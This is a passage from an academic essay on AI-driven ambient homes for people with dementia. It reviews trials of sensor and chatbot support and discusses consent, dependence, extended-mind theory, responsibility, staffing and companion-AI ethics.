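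People with the full package rated their quality of life lower over two years, by the equivalent of about 38 days in full health. Howard and colleagues advise caution because many of these ratings were missing and carers' ratings showed no such difference. Fewer people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage daily activities (14 against 29), but more moved because of worries about safety (12 against 4), though these numbers are small. Howard and colleagues suggest that the equipment may have made people more aware of dangers. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* reports interviews consistent with this, in which activity data sometimes gave families and staff new worries. A home that collects far more data could add to these worries.

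The ATTILA trial can't show that adaptive AI would fail, because it mostly tested simple devices with fixed functions. Of 888 devices installed in the full-package group, 338 were for safety and 160 were reminders, while 12 were for communication and four for leisure, so the trial provides almost no evidence about emotional or social support. The equipment also often didn't match people's needs. Software that adjusts itself after installation might correct some of these mismatches, but it can't make up for a missing sensor. Still, ATTILA's package was sensible and backed by professional assessment, and it produced no clear delay in moves to residential care, so the home Krueger describes needs its own trial before anyone relies on it to do better.

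Smarter Safer Homes, a system tested in an Australian trial, came closer to an ambient home. In *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 195 older people to usual care or to usual care plus sensors around the house and under the mattress. Software learned each person's normal pattern over 21 days and flagged departures from it in activities such as moving about, washing and preparing meals. If a departure lasted two days, the care provider was meant to phone or email someone. At six months, quality of life related to social care was 0.045 points higher in the group with sensors, which is less than the 0.08 the team had treated as a meaningful difference. At twelve months the gap was 0.031 and no longer statistically significant. The two estimates are close, so the benefit may not have shrunk much, but the pandemic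 disrupted the trial and only 130 people entered the analysis. The groups did not differ in depression or daily functioning. The trial excluded people whose cognitive impairment was too severe for them to consent, and the system relied on people to respond to the changes it detected.

Adaptive AI has had its most direct test in conversation. *Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing* (Meng, Que and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot designed to help people with cognitive impairment tell their life stories. It was built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It asked people with milder impairment open questions and gave the rest simple yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The study matched 20 people in ten pairs. One person in each pair used the chatbot for ten minutes, and the other had a similar session without the personalisation. On scales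 running from 10 to 50, scores for positive feelings improved by 2 points more with the chatbot, and scores for negative feelings by 4.2 points more. Psychiatrists who didn't know which participants had used the chatbot also rated the chatbot users' own words as slightly better memoirs.

The result is promising for a single short session, but allocation wasn't random, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until the evening. The adaptation was also modest, because the system only used a test score to choose between rules the researchers had fixed in advance. The interviews bear on Heersmink's worry about identity. Most users felt that the story was still theirs, while a few found that the rewriting didn't sound like them and wanted to check it. Several liked that the chatbot was patient and never interrupted.

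Meng and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kang and others, in which 80 people with dementia living in the community received regular AI care calls for seven months. Their depression scores fell and their memory improved. Better memory is surprising in a progressive disease, and the result needs to be replicated.

Two studies should provide more evidence. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) describes a test of whether a home device can help people keep to their medication. In the UK Dementia Research Institute's smart homes, an automated service began talking with residents in late August 2026. Serban and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis in Dementia Care*, plan to collect data for at least six months to see whether people keep using the service,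 whether it saves staff time and whether changes in speech can reveal cognitive decline. Because it is a feasibility study, it will show more about whether people with dementia will talk to such a system than about whether the system keeps them at home for longer.

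## Risks to autonomy and to care relationships

Krueger ends his article by listing worries that he thinks need further discussion: security and safety, misinterpretation and error, bias in how the technology is rolled out, privacy, diminished autonomy and social isolation. He calls them all substantive. His only reply is that AI still holds promise and that philosophers should help decide how to use it justly. That is a reason to keep working on the idea, but it answers none of the worries, and some of them get worse as the home gets better at doing what Krueger wants.

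Other risks are familiar from ordinary connected devices. A thief who takes Otto's notebook learns where he goes, but an intruder who gets into Joan's home system could also unlock her door or turn off her heating. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care*, point out that a fall detector calibrated on younger or healthier bodies may misread frail ones. Many AI tools also depend on a reliable internet connection, digital skills and stable housing. An ambient home needs sensors in the walls as well, so people in insecure or rented housing would probably be the last to get one. Better testing and public money could reduce these problems, but the threat to autonomy is harder to remove through design, because it comes from the home being ambient.

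### Consenting to something that goes unnoticed

Suppose Joan agreed to the system soon after her diagnosis, when she understood it well. Three years later she has forgotten the conversation, and the system has learned to do things that nobody described to her. Her son could ask for her consent again, but the more smoothly the system works, the less he can show her when he explains it.

She would also find it hard to question. She can complain about a song that annoys her, but if the evening lighting makes her drowsy, she will probably just think she is tired. She can't switch the system off unless she knows it exists. Even if she does switch it off, her son has good reasons to switch it back on, because it also runs the heating and warns him about falls.

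Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues warn that monitoring can become intrusive surveillance when someone can't fully consent or meaningfully withdraw, and that relatives, clinicians, insurers and companies may share the data without transparent oversight. They want safeguards that adapt as the person's capacity changes, and suggest measures such as processing data on the device instead of in the cloud and checking in with the person instead of monitoring continuously. Check-ins make the home's technology less ambient, but they give Joan a chance to refuse. She may be able to say that she doesn't want the lamp on even if she can't weigh up a data policy.

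Without refusals of this kind, the system can get Joan's tastes wrong and then keep collecting evidence that seems to support the error. Suppose it is choosing between hymns and jazz. Jazz would settle her on seven evenings in ten and hymns on six, but the system starts without this information. It tries jazz twice and she settles on neither evening, which would happen by chance 9% of the time. If it then plays whatever has worked best so far, it will play hymns every night, record that she settles more often than not, and never collect the evidence about jazz that would correct the error. After a few months, she may know the hymns so well that she comes to respond to them better than to jazz.

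Engineers can make a system try the alternatives occasionally, though this makes some evenings worse. Doing so helps the system choose between songs, but not if it has misclassified what Joan is doing.

People make this mistake too. Boddington (2025), in *Dementia care*, draws on a research team that has spent more than 500 days observing hospitals in England and Wales. The team found no malpractice, but in one typical sequence, a patient with dementia tries to get up to use the toilet, and a nurse explains that they don't need to because they are wearing a continence pad. The patient keeps trying, which looks irrational, so staff raise the bed rails. The patient then climbs over the rails and risks a fall. Such patients were common enough to have a name, "climbers". Staff also tended to see walking around the ward as "wandering" and as confirmation of the diagnosis, although the patient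 might only have wanted to stretch their legs or escape the boredom.

None of this involved AI, and a home that uses AI might do better than a ward. Boddington contrasts the body's own rhythms with the timetables that institutions impose, and a home that learns when Joan likes to eat doesn't need a fixed timetable. But a designer who programs it to detect "wandering" builds the ward's assumption about walking into her home.

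Boddington's broader, humanistic criticism is that a record of someone's movements can be accurate and still miss what they were doing, because human behaviour is more than bodily movement and takes understanding to read. She fears that people will come to trust the record more than the person. Some wards put a forget-me-not or butterfly symbol above the bed of a patient with dementia. Staff generally took it to mean advanced dementia, underestimated what the patient could do, and sometimes stopped talking to them. A message to Joan's son that she had a calm night could do similar harm if he stops asking her how she slept.

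### When the support goes away

In an invented example of dependence, Joan manages 4 of 10 daily tasks unaided and 7 with the system. After a year the company withdraws it, and she manages 3, one fewer than before she had it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold use the phrase "all – or more than" for how much of the benefit is lost with a cognitive extender. Joan has lost more than all of it, since losing all of it would have returned her to 4.

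In a healthy person, the obvious explanation for such a drop is disuse. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app. She gets around the city very competently, but would have hardly any navigation skill without it. Joan's numbers are harder to interpret because her illness would have progressed anyway. If she would have dropped to 3 without the system, it did not harm her abilities. If she would have stayed at 4, she has lost one task through disuse. If she would have dropped to 2, the system preserved an ability, perhaps by keeping her in practice. To tell which of these happened, researchers would need to compare her with similar people who never had the system.

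In all three cases the fall from seven tasks to three is sudden, whereas the illness alone would usually give her family time to adjust. She may also have thrown away the labels and lists that the system made unnecessary. It would be sensible to keep them and to have the home prompt her through a task instead of doing it for her. Still, few people would give up a year of managing seven tasks to protect one task. How much the dependence matters depends on how likely she is to lose the system and on who decides.

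### Companies, councils and the contents of a mind

*Relational equality for extended minds* (Carter, 2025) discusses two ways people can lose such support: a company can withdraw its software, or the authorities can move someone out of their home. Carter divides the extended mind thesis into two claims and derives an interest, or stake, from each. Krueger uses Carter's account of non-dominating care.

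Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, that people rely on their surroundings to support their thinking. This reliance gives them an interest in surroundings that support their thinking, but only where the thinking serves something they value. Carter adds this condition because more thinking is not always better. Surroundings that helped someone ruminate, for instance, would usually make their life worse. So Joan has an interest in a home that helps her ring her sister, if she cares about doing so, but no general interest in a home that makes her sharper.

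The second claim is that external things can be part of a mind. Carter derives from this an interest in "extended mental authenticity". She uses the philosopher John Christman's test, under which a belief or desire is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it on reflection, across a variety of circumstances. If a hypnotist gives a committed smoker a disgust for cigarettes, the smoker's health may improve, but something has still gone wrong because the disgust is alien to them. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a saboteur who rewrites it wrongs him in the same way. Carter thinks the test needs some adjustment for people with dementia, since it seems to demand a certain level of mental performance.

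Although Carter doesn't conclude that people should extend their minds, which exposes them to theft and tampering that a skull would prevent, she thinks those who have done so have a stake in what happens to the extension. She regards both interests as core interests, which people have simply because they are persons, so anyone who treats others as equals has to give them serious weight.

Cloud software puts them at risk. People used to buy a program outright, but many now pay a continuing fee for one that works only while the company supports it. Carter mentions the phone maker LG, which announced in April 2025 that it was closing its software upgrade service. She argues that without proper regulation, such companies dominate their users. Compensation may not put this right, and she suggests that justice might require public ownership of the servers. A refund wouldn't give Joan back her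 four tasks. A rule requiring the home's basic functions to keep working without the company's servers would protect her better, and would demand less than public ownership.

Carter's other case is the British practice of forcing people with dementia out of their homes for care. She argues that if someone has become closely enough paired with their home, removing them damages who they are. She doesn't rule out every such move, but she wants strong justification and strict checks on the people who decide. An ambient home would make removal more harmful and could also make assessments misleading. If assessors test Joan in hospital, where she manages three tasks, they may conclude that she can't return home, the one place where she manages seven. They should assess her at home with the system running.

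Most of this depends only on the first interest, and so only on the claim that surroundings support thinking. The second interest seems to require that the home is part of Joan's mind, which is doubtful if she hasn't noticed the system. But authenticity also matters inside the head, where the hypnotist did the damage. If months of music and lighting give Joan tastes she would have rejected, she has grounds for complaint whether or not the home is part of her mind.

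### Credit, blame and responsibility

A home that changes what Joan can do may also change what others hold her responsible for. Telakivi and colleagues count someone as a moral agent if they can choose freely, can work out from moral reasons what they ought to do, and are motivated and able to do it. They use invented cases to argue that an AI extender can enable a person to meet one of these conditions or prevent them from meeting it.

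Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice when he has upset someone. A helmet that reads faces and voices lets him notice and think about what to do. Reko, by contrast, lets an AI assistant plan his days until the device makes his choices for him. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes misfires and shows him events that never happened, and he starts to base moral decisions on them.

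None of these people has dementia, but Joan would be in Jari's position if her home put her life story together incorrectly. Telakivi and colleagues think Reko and Jari would probably recover their abilities if they stopped using the devices, although habit and lost skills could make this difficult. Joan's prospects are worse because she is less able to stop and her illness may prevent her from relearning what she has lost.

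Ilari, another of their characters, is a young athlete with ADHD who disturbs and bullies his teammates when he is anxious. His coach blames the condition and praises him when he manages to stay calm. Once a smartwatch starts warning him in time to calm himself, it is no longer clear how much praise he deserves. Blame is the greater danger for Joan, because if the home keeps her calm on most evenings, her son may come to expect this and be angry with her on the evenings when it doesn't.

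Telakivi and colleagues suggest that an extender may count as part of the agent when it makes moral agency possible, and as an outside obstacle when it undermines that agency. This matches how people talk about such cases, but it makes the boundary of a person depend on whether the technology turned out well. People's own memories also mislead them, and are still theirs. It seems better to ask who could have foreseen and prevented a failure. Telakivi and colleagues say responsibility may lie with the designer or the user, depending on the case. In an ambient home, though, Joan may be living with settings that her son chose.

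### More company, or less

Supporters of AI in care often say that it will free carers to spend time with people. Suppose a care worker visits Joan for 30 minutes, spends 20 of them on prompts, checks and records, and has 10 left to talk. If AI in Joan's home takes over 15 minutes of that work, Joan could have 25 minutes of conversation, or the council could cut the visit to 15 minutes and leave her with the same 10.

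The technology itself doesn't determine which of these happens. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues fear that AI will legitimise lower staffing, and that services which adopt it mainly to save money will meet people's physical needs but neglect their emotional ones. Boddington notes that hospital wards prioritise things that are easy to measure over many other aspects of care. The warmth of a visit is harder to measure than its length. Making Joan's home safer for her to be in alone also makes it easier for other people to leave her without company.

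The sums also depend on separating work from company, but making a sandwich together is both. According to *How do Persons With Dementia Suffer?*, successful caregiving also makes the person feel at home. Technology may not have that effect. *The smart home, a true home?* argues that smart home devices can disrupt older people's experience of home. But some chores can be handed over without loss to anyone. A son who no longer has to ring four times a day about taking tablets may well be better company when he visits.

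O'Fee, Vijaykumar and Craig (2026), in *Examining public acceptance of AI versus human-centric dementia care*, asked 76 adults in England aged 55 to 64 to rate how acceptable they found 20 short invented scenarios. The scenarios covered the five stages of NHS England's dementia pathway. Care came from either an AI smart home or human professionals, and the provider was either fully in charge or moderately involved. The table gives the average ratings, where higher means more acceptable.

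| Stage | AI, full | AI, moderate | Human, full | Human, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing well | 3.46 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.51 |
| Diagnosing well | 3.25 | 3.98 | 4.09 | 3.29 |
| Supporting well | 3.22 | 3.80 | 4.34 | 2.30 |
| Living well | 3.55 | 3.40 | 4.44 | 2.65 |
| Dying well | 2.59 | 3.93 | 4.48 | 2.23 |

People rated full human care highest at every stage, although its lead over moderate AI was not statistically significant at the first two stages. At the "living well" stage, which fits Krueger's home most closely, they rated full and moderate AI about equally. They objected much more to full AI at the end of life.

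Surprisingly, moderate human care came last in the final three stages, probably because of how the options were defined. Moderate AI care included human oversight, while moderate human care left patients to manage part of their condition themselves, so people may have been objecting to too little help. They also thought moderate human care was what would probably happen. At the "living well" stage, they rated it the most likely of the four options, at 4.58, against 3.41 for full human care.

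So the realistic alternative to an AI home may often be less care rather than a devoted carer. That strengthens Krueger's case, but only if services don't use the home as a reason to cut care further. The ratings are weak evidence about living in such a home, because the scenarios described the technology vaguely and O'Fee and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosed neurocognitive disorder.

### Comfort from a machine

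Emotional support is the hardest part of care to hand over, because the machine feels nothing for Joan. Krueger and Tom Roberts explain people's feelings towards artificial agents through fictionalism. On this view, people who confide in a chatbot know that it has no feelings but join in a make-believe that it does, much as they might with a character in a television series. Often they do this without deciding to, as when someone thanks a voice assistant. Their own feelings are real, and are likely to be stronger the more they imagine that the agent's life continues between conversations.

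This works well for a user who could say, if asked, that it is only a machine, but Joan may not be able to. Her son knows that the voice from the speaker is a recording of him, but she may think he is in the next room and go to look for him. Someone else could find comfort in a chatbot that imitates her dead husband while knowing it is a fiction, but a widow who has forgotten her husband's death might take it as proof that he is alive.

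Dementia doesn't rule out make-believe, however. Felding studied pet robots in a nursing home for people with dementia and found that many interactions were playful, though many also involved disruptions. Playfulness suggests pretence, although people can also play with something they believe is alive. The widow's later behaviour, such as whether she lays a place for her husband at dinner, may be a better sign of whether she is pretending than what she says to the chatbot.

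Fictionalism applies much less easily to the ambient part of the home, because nobody imagines that a dimming lamp cares about them. So a lamp can calm Joan without deceiving her about who is there, but she may never notice what it is doing, whereas she can hear a voice and tell it to stop. She can also mistake a voice for a person. If the voice introduced itself as the house each time, she would be more likely to notice the system and less likely to mistake it for a person, though it would probably comfort her less than her son's voice would.

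If she did grow fond of it, the company could still change it. When the makers of the companion chatbot Replika removed its erotic features, some users grieved as if they had lost a partner. They knew what had happened and could complain to one another online, whereas Joan might notice only that someone she talks to every evening has turned cold. Krueger and Roberts suggest that companies may owe a special duty of care to vulnerable or isolated people who come to depend on an artificial agent. For Joan, that would mean at least warning her son before an update changes the voice, and letting her keep the old one.
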